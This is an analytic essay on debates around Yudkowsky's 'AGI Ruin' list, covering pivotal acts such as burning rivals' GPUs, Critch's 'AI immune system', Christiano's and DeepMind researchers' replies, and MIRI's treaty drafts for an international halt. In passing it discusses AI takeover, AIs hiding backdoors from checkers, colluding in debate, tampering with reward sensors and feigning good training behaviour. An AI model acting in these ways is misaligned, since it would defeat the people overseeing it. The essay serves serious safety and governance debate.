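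### Weak acts

Yudkowsky rejects weak pivotal acts because, he argues, a group's rivals are about as capable as the group and don't want to be stopped. If the group can't stop them now, it needs an AI that can work out something the group can't. He mocks the idea of having GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments on Twitter to improve public debate, which he says would be cool but would not stop Facebook AI Research.

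But governments could already close every large data center, without any new invention, if they were convinced they should. A fairly weak AI might help convince them, for instance by making the danger obvious. One researcher in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* thought that narrow AI could help people cooperate. Another suspected there might be technical solutions that don't require a general, independently acting AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect governments to respond sensibly to evidence, so his claim that there are no weak pivotal acts is partly a judgment about politics.

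Arbital leaves more room for a limited AI. It says the central question is which pivotal act would let people build a much safer AI by limiting it to that one task. Its most extreme case is an AI that can only produce proofs of theorems chosen in advance by people. A simple program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. It would be very hard for the AI to harm anyone this way, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would save the world. Arbital adds that MIRI would make this kind of AI a high priority if somebody found a good use for it. Yudkowsky went further in 2022, writing that weak pivotal acts don't exist and that there is no reason why they should.

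Even if he is right, an AI strong enough for a pivotal act can still be safe. His premise implies only that such an AI won't be too weak to be dangerous, so developers would have to make it safe in some other way, such as by aligning it or checking what it produces.

### Whether people could check the plan

Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't check the AI's plan because it would rely on facts they don't know, just as a thirteenth-century reader couldn't understand an air conditioner. He adds that they couldn't even be sure of a plan from a hostile human as clever as themselves.

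In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls this claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Like Barak and Edelman, he thinks checking a solution is much easier than finding it, and he says this holds in virtually every field of research and development. For example, most people need a while to find two numbers that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 and 97 do.

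However, somebody checking a machine designed by a possibly hostile AI must confirm both that it does what the AI promised and that it does nothing else, whereas checking a multiplication means confirming only one thing. A customer can often test whether a program gives the right answers in much less time than it took to write, but finding a well-hidden back door could take longer than writing a new program. Christiano's evidence also comes mostly from work by people who weren't trying to trick their colleagues.

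The two men have different products in mind. Christiano's example is a contribution to alignment research, which people could test and argue about for months before relying on it. Yudkowsky's is something like a swarm of nanomachines, which people might be unable to call back. People may well be able to check the research but not the nanomachines. That would help Christiano's case more, because he doesn't think anybody needs the nanomachines.

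One of the DeepMind researchers suggested combining debate with interpretability. In a debate, two AIs criticize each other's answers in front of a human judge, while interpretability tools let people look inside the AIs' networks. If this worked, the judge wouldn't have to find every flaw alone. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently advanced AIs to make deals with each other instead of criticizing each other, so he would trust debate only between weaker systems, if at all.

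### The consequences of intending it

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had a different objection to pivotal acts. He thinks that planning one does harm even if nobody carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he writes that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first group with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force. He had in mind methods such as hacking competitors and deleting their data, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, and threatening them.

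Critch argues that a project planning a pivotal act would have to hire people willing to take a hostile attitude toward the rest of the world, so other institutions wouldn't want to work with them. As the group grew and people came and went, its members would start to distrust one another too. If they did get a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them, and might do something rash. Meanwhile, competitors would hear about the plan from former employees. Fear for their property and perhaps their lives would give these competitors a strong reason to race ahead and take more risks.

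Critch agrees that unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them probably will. He denies that the first group with AGI must destroy the others' hardware. He thinks that long before any group has AGI, a company will probably develop AI with surprising abilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can help regulate the technology. He also thinks humanity should develop ways to disable the hardware of an AI that is out of control, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to do it.

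John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that demonstrations don't usually have this effect. Scientists had shown in gain-of-function research that they could make viruses more dangerous, and the world still hadn't banned such research. He thought a ban on dangerous AI would be harder, because people already understand what a plague is and gain-of-function research doesn't make anyone rich. Yudkowsky called Critch's proposal "obviously impossible in real life" and told him to get gain-of-function research banned first.

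The comparison is good, but it is only one case. Governments have restricted some other dangerous technologies, including nuclear and chemical weapons, with partial success. Some commenters thought a campaign against gain-of-function research might be useful practice for regulating AI, since even a failure would show what doesn't work.

Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the disadvantages of planning a unilateral act without comparing that plan with the alternative. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the preparation for it, during which other laboratories would become afraid. Wentworth saw the point but didn't change his mind. He thought aiming for a unilateral act made success more likely by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for other people's reactions. He didn't explain how he arrived at this estimate.

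Another commenter asked what the group would do the day after it melted the GPUs, since every government would treat it as an enemy and start rebuilding the chip factories. To stop them, the group's AI would have to defeat the world's armed forces, and the group might then have to govern the world. The commenter doubted that such an AI would be much easier to align than one people could trust with everything. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, who hopes that giving the AI a limited task would make alignment easier. Wentworth agreed that melting the existing chips wouldn't be enough, and mentioned propaganda or long-lasting nanomachines as other possibilities.

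One engineer pointed out that a pivotal act would have to reach every rival in the world, including their backups and the spare computers in their storerooms. He compared this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked the machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Stuxnet probably took the resources of two governments to build, and its makers knew exactly what equipment they were attacking, yet by his estimate they destroyed perhaps a tenth of it. A superintelligence would be better at this than two governments, but it would also have many more targets.

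### The AI immune system

Critch's second post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, appeared in June 2022, shortly after Yudkowsky's list. He accepts that no weak AI could bring about the necessary change by itself, but concludes that nobody should try to get the whole change from a single company or AI. Several companies and governments could each do part of the work, in what he calls a pivotal process.

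Critch's example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and devices around the world can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One country might design the devices while others install them on their own territory. He thinks this would be safer than having one laboratory do everything, because the world would change piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier, since fewer people would panic and the laboratory wouldn't need employees willing to break into other people's property. He doesn't predict that humanity will succeed, and he asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that the system would be enough to protect the world.

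Yudkowsky replied in the comments by asking who would run the "global dictatorship" in charge of the devices, how it would monitor every computer, what it would do to countries that refused, and whether it would use drones to kill their leaders. He said he talks about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. In his view, Critch's version sounded gentler only because it was vague, and nobody could tell whether it was less frightening until Critch described it properly.

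He was right that a system like this needs force somewhere. Another participant thought the pulse devices would probably use explosives, so the system would in effect be firing missiles at suspicious computers. Some of those computers might be in China or Russia, and some of the alarms would be false. Somebody else asked whether a rogue AI could hack the system. The system's computers would have to process a lot of complicated data and receive regular updates to recognize a rogue AI, which would make them hard to secure.

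But Yudkowsky did not show that the two approaches are equally coercive. A treaty that most countries sign uses force only against those that break or reject it, and the signatories can change it later, whereas a laboratory that burns everybody's chips uses force against the whole world at once, without asking anyone. Yudkowsky also hasn't met his own demand for detail, since he hasn't described the easier pivotal act he has in mind.

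### Many ordinary contributions

Christiano doubts that any single act, or even a coordinated set of acts, has to be pivotal. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger in several ordinary ways, such as speeding up alignment research and providing convincing evidence that unaligned AI is dangerous. They could also use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. If aligned AIs have already fixed most of the security flaws, taken the easy profits and made the obvious inventions, an escaped AI will find fewer opportunities.

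Arbital's definition would exclude most of this work. If 30 contributions each raised the chance of survival by one percentage point, none of them would be pivotal, but together they could raise it from 50 to 80 percent. Arbital excludes small contributions because researchers who want to write a paper about self-driving trucks and unemployment can always argue that it might help prevent an AI disaster. But Christiano's contributions are much more directly connected to the danger than such a paper would be.

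Yudkowsky worries mainly about the least careful developer. If 20 developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of destroying the world, humanity's chance of survival would be about 12 percent. If better alignment methods cut each developer's risk to 1 percent, the chance of survival would rise to 82 percent. But if one of the 20 ignored those methods and had a 50 percent chance of destroying the world, the chance of survival would be only 41 percent. In this example, ordinary improvements help greatly, but one reckless developer undoes more than half of the benefit. Christiano's third kind of contribution matters most here, because it could limit the damage from the reckless developer's AI.

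He also expects AIs to become useful for alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research overall, they will also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He admits that this doesn't solve the problem, since there is no guarantee that AIs will succeed where people have failed.

Christiano's other objection is that the laboratory in many of Yudkowsky's examples gains overwhelming power and could impose whatever world order it liked, even though it uses that power only for a limited purpose, such as restricting powerful computers. He argues that governments would be right to see this as a threat to their existence. He calls the plan toxic and thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to prepare in secret and how strongly governments would respond.

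The DeepMind researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky about the pivotal act more than about almost anything else on his list. They accepted that somebody must end the period in which a new AI could kill everyone, but not that a few people must do it through a sudden unilateral action. One of them largely agreed with point 6, but thought a plan that people could understand and carry out at their own pace would probably be enough. Another thought humans, rather than an AGI, could do it. The strongest critic said that if anything, Yudkowsky had the situation backwards, because a tiny group wants to build an extremely ambitious and dangerous AGI while most of the world would rather have many limited systems that still create a lot of wealth.

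### Cooperation, power and legitimacy

None of these critics thinks cooperation will be easy. Christiano says that a policy of not building powerful AI would need the kind of international coordination that has often failed even when the danger was unambiguous. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of rising to a new challenge of this size, and the response to COVID made him less confident. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky about how cooperation compares with the alternative, and thinks the chance of a political solution, though low, is much higher than the chance of survival Yudkowsky gives humanity overall.

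A unilateral act needs an aligned AI, and forgetting this makes the act look better than it is. Suppose an AI strong enough for the act has a 1 percent chance of being aligned, and a group with an aligned one has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. The plan then has a 0.5 percent chance of working. Now suppose governments have only a 2 percent chance of agreeing to stop, and the extra time would give researchers a 50 percent chance of solving alignment. That plan has a 1 percent chance, which is twice as high. These numbers are invented, but the more pessimistic someone is about alignment, the less attractive the pivotal act should look to them. Yudkowsky's pessimism therefore counts against the act, unless he thinks an agreement is almost impossible.

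One DeepMind researcher thought that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the danger, or at least to gain time. Raschka found that the best open model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the leading closed model and about three months ahead of the best American open model. An agreement that left out Chinese developers is therefore doubtful as a complete solution and might not gain much time, though they would perhaps advance more slowly without Western models to learn from.

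The power a solution requires depends largely on how much computing a dangerous AI needs. If it needs an enormous data center, inspectors can find the building, and governments already have enough power to close it. Yudkowsky expects that weaker and weaker groups will become able to build AGI with an ever smaller share of the world's computers. If that happens, governments would eventually have to watch ordinary machines everywhere, and a solution would look more like his GPU-burner or the surveillance he accused Critch of hiding. An early agreement would be easier to enforce than a late one, and it might slow the research that makes later enforcement harder.

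Critch and Christiano also care about who has the right to act, while Yudkowsky cares much more about whether anybody survives. But legitimacy also affects the chance of survival. A government that learns of a laboratory's plan may seize its AI or attack it first. The laboratory may also be wrong about its AI, in which case trying to save the world with it would destroy the world. If several institutions have to agree before anyone acts, one of them is more likely to notice the mistake. They could also block an action that was necessary, and Yudkowsky expects that they would.

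## How MIRI moved from a pivotal act to an international halt

Yudkowsky wrote in point 4 of his 2022 list that the world can't just decide not to build AGI. In January 2024, however, MIRI announced that its first objective was to get the major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology much better and could keep it away from malicious or careless developers.

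MIRI thought policy work of this kind was "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed. The difficulties of a halt were so obvious, it explained, that until recently it had "much more hope" in using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, which is roughly what a pivotal act would do.

### Why MIRI changed its strategy

One reason was that MIRI had lost more of its hope in technical alignment work. This made a treaty look better by comparison, because a treaty doesn't need an aligned AI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected, and made it seem more likely that somebody could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no new algorithms. In a fall 2023 poll, MIRI researchers' median estimate was nine years until AGI. By the end of 2024, MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless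 governments jointly suspended frontier AI research.

The other reason was that people took more interest in the danger than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in TIME in March 2023 was the magazine's most-read page for a week. That year, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures, signed a one-sentence statement saying that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a forum in the US Senate at which the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking the participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

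This was good evidence that outsiders wouldn't just laugh at the subject, but much weaker evidence that governments would stop AI development, because signing the statement committed nobody to anything and the three companies whose heads signed it kept building more powerful models.

One MIRI researcher, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the strategy update. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research, especially research that could support safety standards. She also expected that, over the next one to three years, influencing decision makers at AI companies would achieve more than regulation. No major government had agreed to a halt by October 2026, so her doubts about quick success were reasonable.

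Soares and Yudkowsky also thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They wanted people to use a halt to enhance human minds, for example by running scanned brains on computers, and then let the smarter people work on alignment. A commenter on the update replied that serious enhancement was many decades away, while dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. If he is right, the halt would have to last for many decades.

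### The TIME article

Yudkowsky wrote his article in response to an open letter that asked AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. He thought the problem might take decades to solve, and he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would close every large cluster of GPUs, track all GPUs sold, and limit how much computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower this limit as training methods improved.

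He also wanted governments to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that hadn't signed the agreement, and to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. Defenders of the article said that other arms agreements are also backed by force, and that most countries would give in to diplomacy or sanctions first. Critics answered that bombing a data center in China might kill more people than leaving it running would.

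Suppose a strike on a data center has a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss is 2.5 percent of the people alive, so the strike saves lives on average only if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points. Yudkowsky also counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction, which makes a much smaller reduction worth the risk. Someone who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone could still oppose the strike, because ten other data centers might pose the same danger a year later. The case for force is therefore much stronger as the last part of an agreement that covers nearly all data centers than as a policy for one country acting alone.

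### What the drafts would require

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025 with a treaty on its website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Two months later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team published a longer version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Before MIRI's proposals, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a moratorium modeled partly on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

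Both MIRI drafts regulate training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. They also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows how long they would take to complete a training run if they worked nonstop at full speed.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
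|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers report the run, and inspectors approve and monitor it | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |

So a group that hid 16 chips in a basement would need at least two years to reach the banned level. Leading developers passed that level long ago. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by 2025 developers had trained around 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a successor on that scale or put more than 10²³ further operations into improving an old one.

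A limit on operations wouldn't work for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, and the basement group could train in three days what had once taken it two years. The transformer (the network design behind today's language models) alone saved about as much computing as two ordinary years of progress.

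The drafts therefore also restrict research. Governments would ban or supervise work on better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to train AIs on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues admit banning research is normally a bad idea.

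The two drafts differ most in who would be in charge. The treaty on the book's website sets up an international agency under a council of 15 countries, which would decide most things by majority vote. In the November version, the United States and China alone form the first council, and both must agree to every decision. Scher and colleagues chose these two because of their lead in the field. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but let everyone else continue, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

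This arrangement reflects the balance of power more realistically, but it gives each country a veto. If one of them cheated, the council could do little, and the other would have to rely on its own spies, sanctions and weapons. Both drafts keep Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes but attach more conditions. They permit cyberattacks and military strikes against projects trying to build superintelligence, but only as a last resort and on credible evidence.

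As a fallback, MIRI proposed an "off switch" in 2024, meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if governments later decided they had to. MIRI's *Summary* of the November draft describes how the United States and China could get from there to a full halt. They would start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and by tracking AI chips at home. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs, and only then negotiate limits.

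Scher and colleagues think it is very dangerous to have an off switch and wait to use it, because nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained an AI that can do great harm, governments have to control every computer that could run it, which is much harder than controlling the few places that could train it.

### The case against a halt

One objection to a halt is that governments won't agree to it. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to do so. MIRI answers in its summary that people often say a policy lacks political support right up until it suddenly gains it, perhaps after a crisis. Such shifts do happen, but that doesn't tell us how often unpopular policies succeed. MIRI also thinks there may be little time to wait for a crisis of the right size.

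Even a popular treaty might not stop every country. The drafters note that India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea signed it, left and built them anyway. Most people consider that treaty a success because only a few countries have the bomb. A treaty on superintelligence with the same record would fail completely if MIRI is right that one superintelligence is enough to kill everyone.

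MIRI can reply that AI chips are easier to control than uranium in one way, because inspectors would have few factories to watch. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Existing chips are more of a problem. A country that expelled its inspectors and ran 100,000 H100s at half speed would pass the banned level in under six hours, and could finish a run a thousand times that size in about eight months. Scher and colleagues concede that other countries might have little time to react. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the warning to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues left this out to make the agreement more acceptable and to let people keep using the AI they have.

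*Treaty-Following AI* points out that agreements on advanced AI would face difficulties even if every country negotiated in good faith. Governments dislike intrusive monitoring, and countries that gave something up in return for a share of AI's benefits would have to trust the others to keep providing it.

Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if someone built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a good answer to someone who expects alignment to succeed, but MIRI thinks it will almost certainly fail if developers continue as they are, in which case nobody would control the superintelligence. The answer that fits MIRI's own view is that even a fairly oppressive inspection system is better than extinction.

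Some researchers prefer a short pause, during which early AGIs could do most of the work on alignment. Scher and colleagues reply that AIs weak enough to be safe may not solve alignment quickly, and that stronger ones might not be trying to help. They think the plan might work but call it an irresponsible gamble. They don't show that a halt lasting decades would be less risky. In that time, someone could run a secret project or a government could withdraw. Their draft agreement would let a country withdraw after a year's notice, though the other members could use that year to dismantle what it would need to resume AI development.

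### Whether a halt is a pivotal act

An international halt that lasted long enough would count as pivotal under Arbital's definition. It doesn't require an AI, so it is the weakest possible kind of weak pivotal act, and Yudkowsky had said that no weak pivotal acts exist. Governments have no more power to close data centers than they had in 2022, but MIRI has changed its mind about whether they might use that power.

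The halt would work much more like the pivotal process that Critch proposed than like a pivotal act. Many institutions would act openly and in stages, and no AI company would have to overpower the others. In its drafts, MIRI answers the questions about enforcement that Yudkowsky had put to Critch by proposing a council, registers of chips, and sanctions followed by force. Critch's process would do more to defend the world against rogue AIs while companies kept developing AI, whereas MIRI would stop companies from making more capable AIs.

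MIRI has abandoned the political judgment in point 4 but kept its technical condition, that progress in both chips and software must stop everywhere. The most extreme provisions in the drafts, the restrictions on research and chip design, are meant to meet that condition. The case for a halt also relies on fewer of MIRI's other claims. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, so governments could support one without believing in nanotechnology or a takeoff that lasts a few days.

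A halt postpones the first critical try, because somebody will still have to run a superintelligence for the first time once the halt ends. MIRI's leaders hope this will happen after years of successful research, with no competitor close behind.

### Steps toward coordination in 2026

More people called for a halt after the book came out. A statement in October 2025 asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The statement gained over 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

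In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signers wanted to prepare for coordination and weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Their request is close to MIRI's off switch, and it came from people whose own employers would have to stop. The letter also supports MIRI's account of what keeps companies from stopping, as does Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which describes a growing agreement among developers that they may soon need to slow down but that no company can risk doing it alone.

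The US government had already shown it could restrict a finished model quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined it. These measures limited who could use the models but didn't stop either company from training the next one.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its development and promised outside evaluators permanent access to his company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within a day or so. Andrea Miotti of the nonprofit ControlAI objected in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing" about the danger. That overstates the case, because a slowdown could give researchers more time and would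 need much the same inspections as a ban. But he is right that slower development can still lead to extinction. Miotti also pointed to a British bill to prohibit superintelligence that the MP Alex Sobel had introduced on 8 September, and to similar legislation announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

President Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. The day after Amodei's essay, he told a reporter, "Whoever wins AI wins," according to the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

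On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The two sides planned another exchange by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, September 2026).

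Four days later Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it loses only some of its reputation. It could make the companies more careful, but it doesn't limit training.

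The US–China dialogue matters more for MIRI's plan. The two countries hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Soares told the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), that an agreement between them would be enough to keep any company or other country from continuing alone. He wants both countries to treat advanced chips like the material for nuclear bombs, with known locations and international monitoring.

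By October the two governments had roughly reached the second stage of MIRI's path, in which officials set up channels to talk, though they hadn't finished the first. Neither had agreed to tell the other how many chips it had or to limit a training run. Cooperation looks less hopeless than Yudkowsky thought in 2022. But a government gives up very little by talking about accidents, and a halt would require Trump to give up a race he says America is winning. IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* summarizes an interview published on 21 October in which Soares still put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 50 percent.

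## How alignment researchers judged the list as a whole

The two fullest replies to Yudkowsky's list appeared in the summer of 2022, one from Christiano and one from members of DeepMind's alignment team. These researchers accept that a powerful AI with the wrong goals could take over the world, but they reject Yudkowsky's account of what it would take to prevent that.

### What Christiano grants

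*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* came out about a week after the list. It has 19 agreements, 27 disagreements that Christiano says he mostly states without argument, and a short verdict on Yudkowsky's reasoning.

Christiano agrees with the list on several points that would alarm most people. He thinks humanity is much more likely to lose power to AI permanently than to kill itself with destructive physical technologies. He thinks AI this dangerous could plausibly exist soon, and he expects no strong consensus about the danger until AI threatens a catastrophe every year. Even with a consensus, he thinks the world might respond in a totally unproductive way. He also agrees that AI might take over in an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little hope of keeping control over very powerful unaligned AIs.

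He also concedes much about the technical problem. He doubts anyone could write down a reward that he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximize. If the reward depends on what a camera shows, for instance, the AI can tamper with the camera. He also thinks a sufficiently capable AI could have almost any motivation and still do well in training, because doing well is how it keeps its influence. He adds that researchers in other fields often choose problems that look just within reach, whereas people work on alignment because it matters, so nobody has made sure it is solvable.

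Part of Christiano's disagreement with Yudkowsky may be about when powerful AI will arrive. In the comments, Christiano guessed about a 15 percent chance of a singularity by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040, meaning roughly that AI would have the world economy doubling every year or two. One reader said his own view was about what Christiano would think if he expected AI much sooner. If Christiano gave 2030 a 50 percent chance, the reader argued, he should also expect a faster takeoff, less useful research beforehand and less competence from governments. This is a good point, because several of Christiano's hopes depend on having more time. In the future the reader imagined for him, the alignment field would have had 13 more years to grow by 2035, and the singularity would still be at least five years away.

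### The charge of overconfidence

Christiano's main complaint is that Yudkowsky is too confident. He says Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". He uses the word "overconfident" in five of his 27 disagreements.

Yudkowsky seems to infer the difficulty of alignment largely from his own failure to solve it. Christiano answers that society has spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. MIRI looked for a formula for corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) and didn't find one, but Christiano considers this only weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

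Christiano also accuses Yudkowsky of treating unknown ideas unequally. Yudkowsky readily believes that a future AI will find some way to cause trouble, even though nobody can say which. But when one version of a research proposal fails, he tends to give up on the whole approach, as if future researchers would never find a version that works. Yudkowsky could reply that a superintelligence will be much better at finding things than a human researcher. Christiano accepts this difference but thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates it and treats it as a difference in kind. The researchers would also have years to work, and perhaps help from weaker AIs.

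Christiano also argues that if the past 20 years had confirmed Yudkowsky's intuitions, those intuitions should help him predict things better than people who don't share them. Christiano offered to make predictions on any question Yudkowsky chose. The relevant predictions by Yudkowsky that Christiano knew of had gone badly. He had bet that physicists were wrong about the Higgs boson, and he had expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Two misses are a small sample, but both are about how research works, and Yudkowsky is very confident about that subject in his list.

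Christiano allows that someone can have good intuitions without a record of predictions. A mathematician may have a reliable sense of which theorems are true because she has proved many similar ones. But if two such mathematicians disagree, they settle it with a proof, so he thinks Yudkowsky should be more interested in making his arguments explicit. A commenter who had debated Yudkowsky, and had often heard from him how hard the ideas behind his view were to explain, went further and argued that anyone who understood them well enough to be so confident would have found it easier. That inference seems a bit hasty, since some people are bad at explaining what they know, but the difficulty does give everyone else less reason to share Yudkowsky's confidence.

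Christiano admits that his own list contains little argument. This is a bigger problem for his strong claims, such as that checking work is much easier than doing it in virtually every field, than for the points where he says only that nobody knows. There, he doesn't have to prove the opposite of Yudkowsky's claim to show that Yudkowsky hasn't proved it. After a commenter objected, Christiano withdrew his claim that AIs would make human contributions to alignment obsolete well before they needed a superhuman understanding of the world, because people and AIs would still have different strengths.

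### MIRI's answer

Yudkowsky's best answer is that uncertainty is a reason for pessimism. If engineers overlook something important about a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than they expected. On this view, only a small share of possible futures are good for humanity, so what people don't know about AI will mostly hurt them. One researcher, who reviewed Christiano's post when the discussion site LessWrong looked back at 2022, thought Christiano had failed to address this argument.

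Whether that is right depends on how many things have to go well. If survival requires ten independent things, each with a 70 percent chance of going right, the chance of survival is below 3 percent, even though each one is likely to go right. If instead there are five independent ways to solve alignment, each with a 20 percent chance of working, and only one has to work, the chance of success is 67 percent.

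Soares argued in July 2022 that the world is like the first case. Christiano's twenty-first disagreement puts it closer to the second. He points out that people who want to solve alignment certainly exist, while AIs that want to cause trouble will exist only if those people have already failed at significant parts of it. Both patterns probably apply to some extent, since a company needs only one method that works, but the company and its competitors all have to use it. The rocket comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that not knowing makes things safe, but it doesn't justify a probability of 95 or 99 percent unless the target is also that narrow.

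Yudkowsky often gives another answer to the complaint about predictions, which is that his claims are about "powerful" AI, and that one can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. This reasoning, which he also illustrates with chess, is legitimate, but it means that what happens before powerful AI arrives can't do much to confirm his view either. Christiano had complained of this in their 2021 debate, and in 2022 he called Yudkowsky's record of predictions impossible to assess.

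The reviewer leaned toward MIRI's side on most technical questions but had a lot of sympathy for the charge of overconfidence. She called the Higgs prediction "incredibly biased". However, she thought people on Christiano's side were often overconfident in the other direction, though Christiano less than most, and that they failed to convey in their writing how reckless the present course is. She asked readers to imagine a company that wants to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the blast away from Earth, using a theory nobody fully understands. No one would need to prove the plan will fail before asking the company to stop. That seems right, so someone can accept all of Christiano's criticism and still want a halt.

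The reviewer also traced at least five of Christiano's 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky to the dispute over takeoff speed. The 27 are therefore not independent reasons to doubt Yudkowsky, since a fast takeoff would undermine several of them at once.

In a comment on the review, Yudkowsky objected to being described as thinking that people can solve alignment on paper. He thought that neither theory nor experiments on weak, safe systems would be enough, and that humanity should "back off and augment" its own intelligence first. When somebody asked how the smarter people would then solve the problem, he replied that they could do it however they liked. He said he had guesses, but that any group that still needed his hints should wait. Another reader found this coy. His reply doesn't address Christiano's complaint that he keeps too much of his argument to himself.

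### Eight researchers at DeepMind

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, written up by Victoria Krakovna, gives the anonymous views of eight people on all 43 points. *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, The Sharp Left Turn*, an interview about this and two of her other posts, describes her as a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

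The table sorts the points the team singled out by which part of Yudkowsky's list they come from. The other 14 points fell into none of the three groups.

| Part of the list | Most agreement | Most disagreement | Most controversial within the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: why the problem is lethal (1–9) | 1, 2, 8 | 6 | 4, 5, 7, 9 |
| B.1: from safe training to dangerous use (10–15) | 14 | none | 13, 15 |
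| B.2: giving an AI a chosen goal (16–24) | 16, 18, 23 | 24 | 17, 21, 22 |
| B.3: seeing what an AI is thinking (25–33) | 28 | none | 30, 32, 33 |
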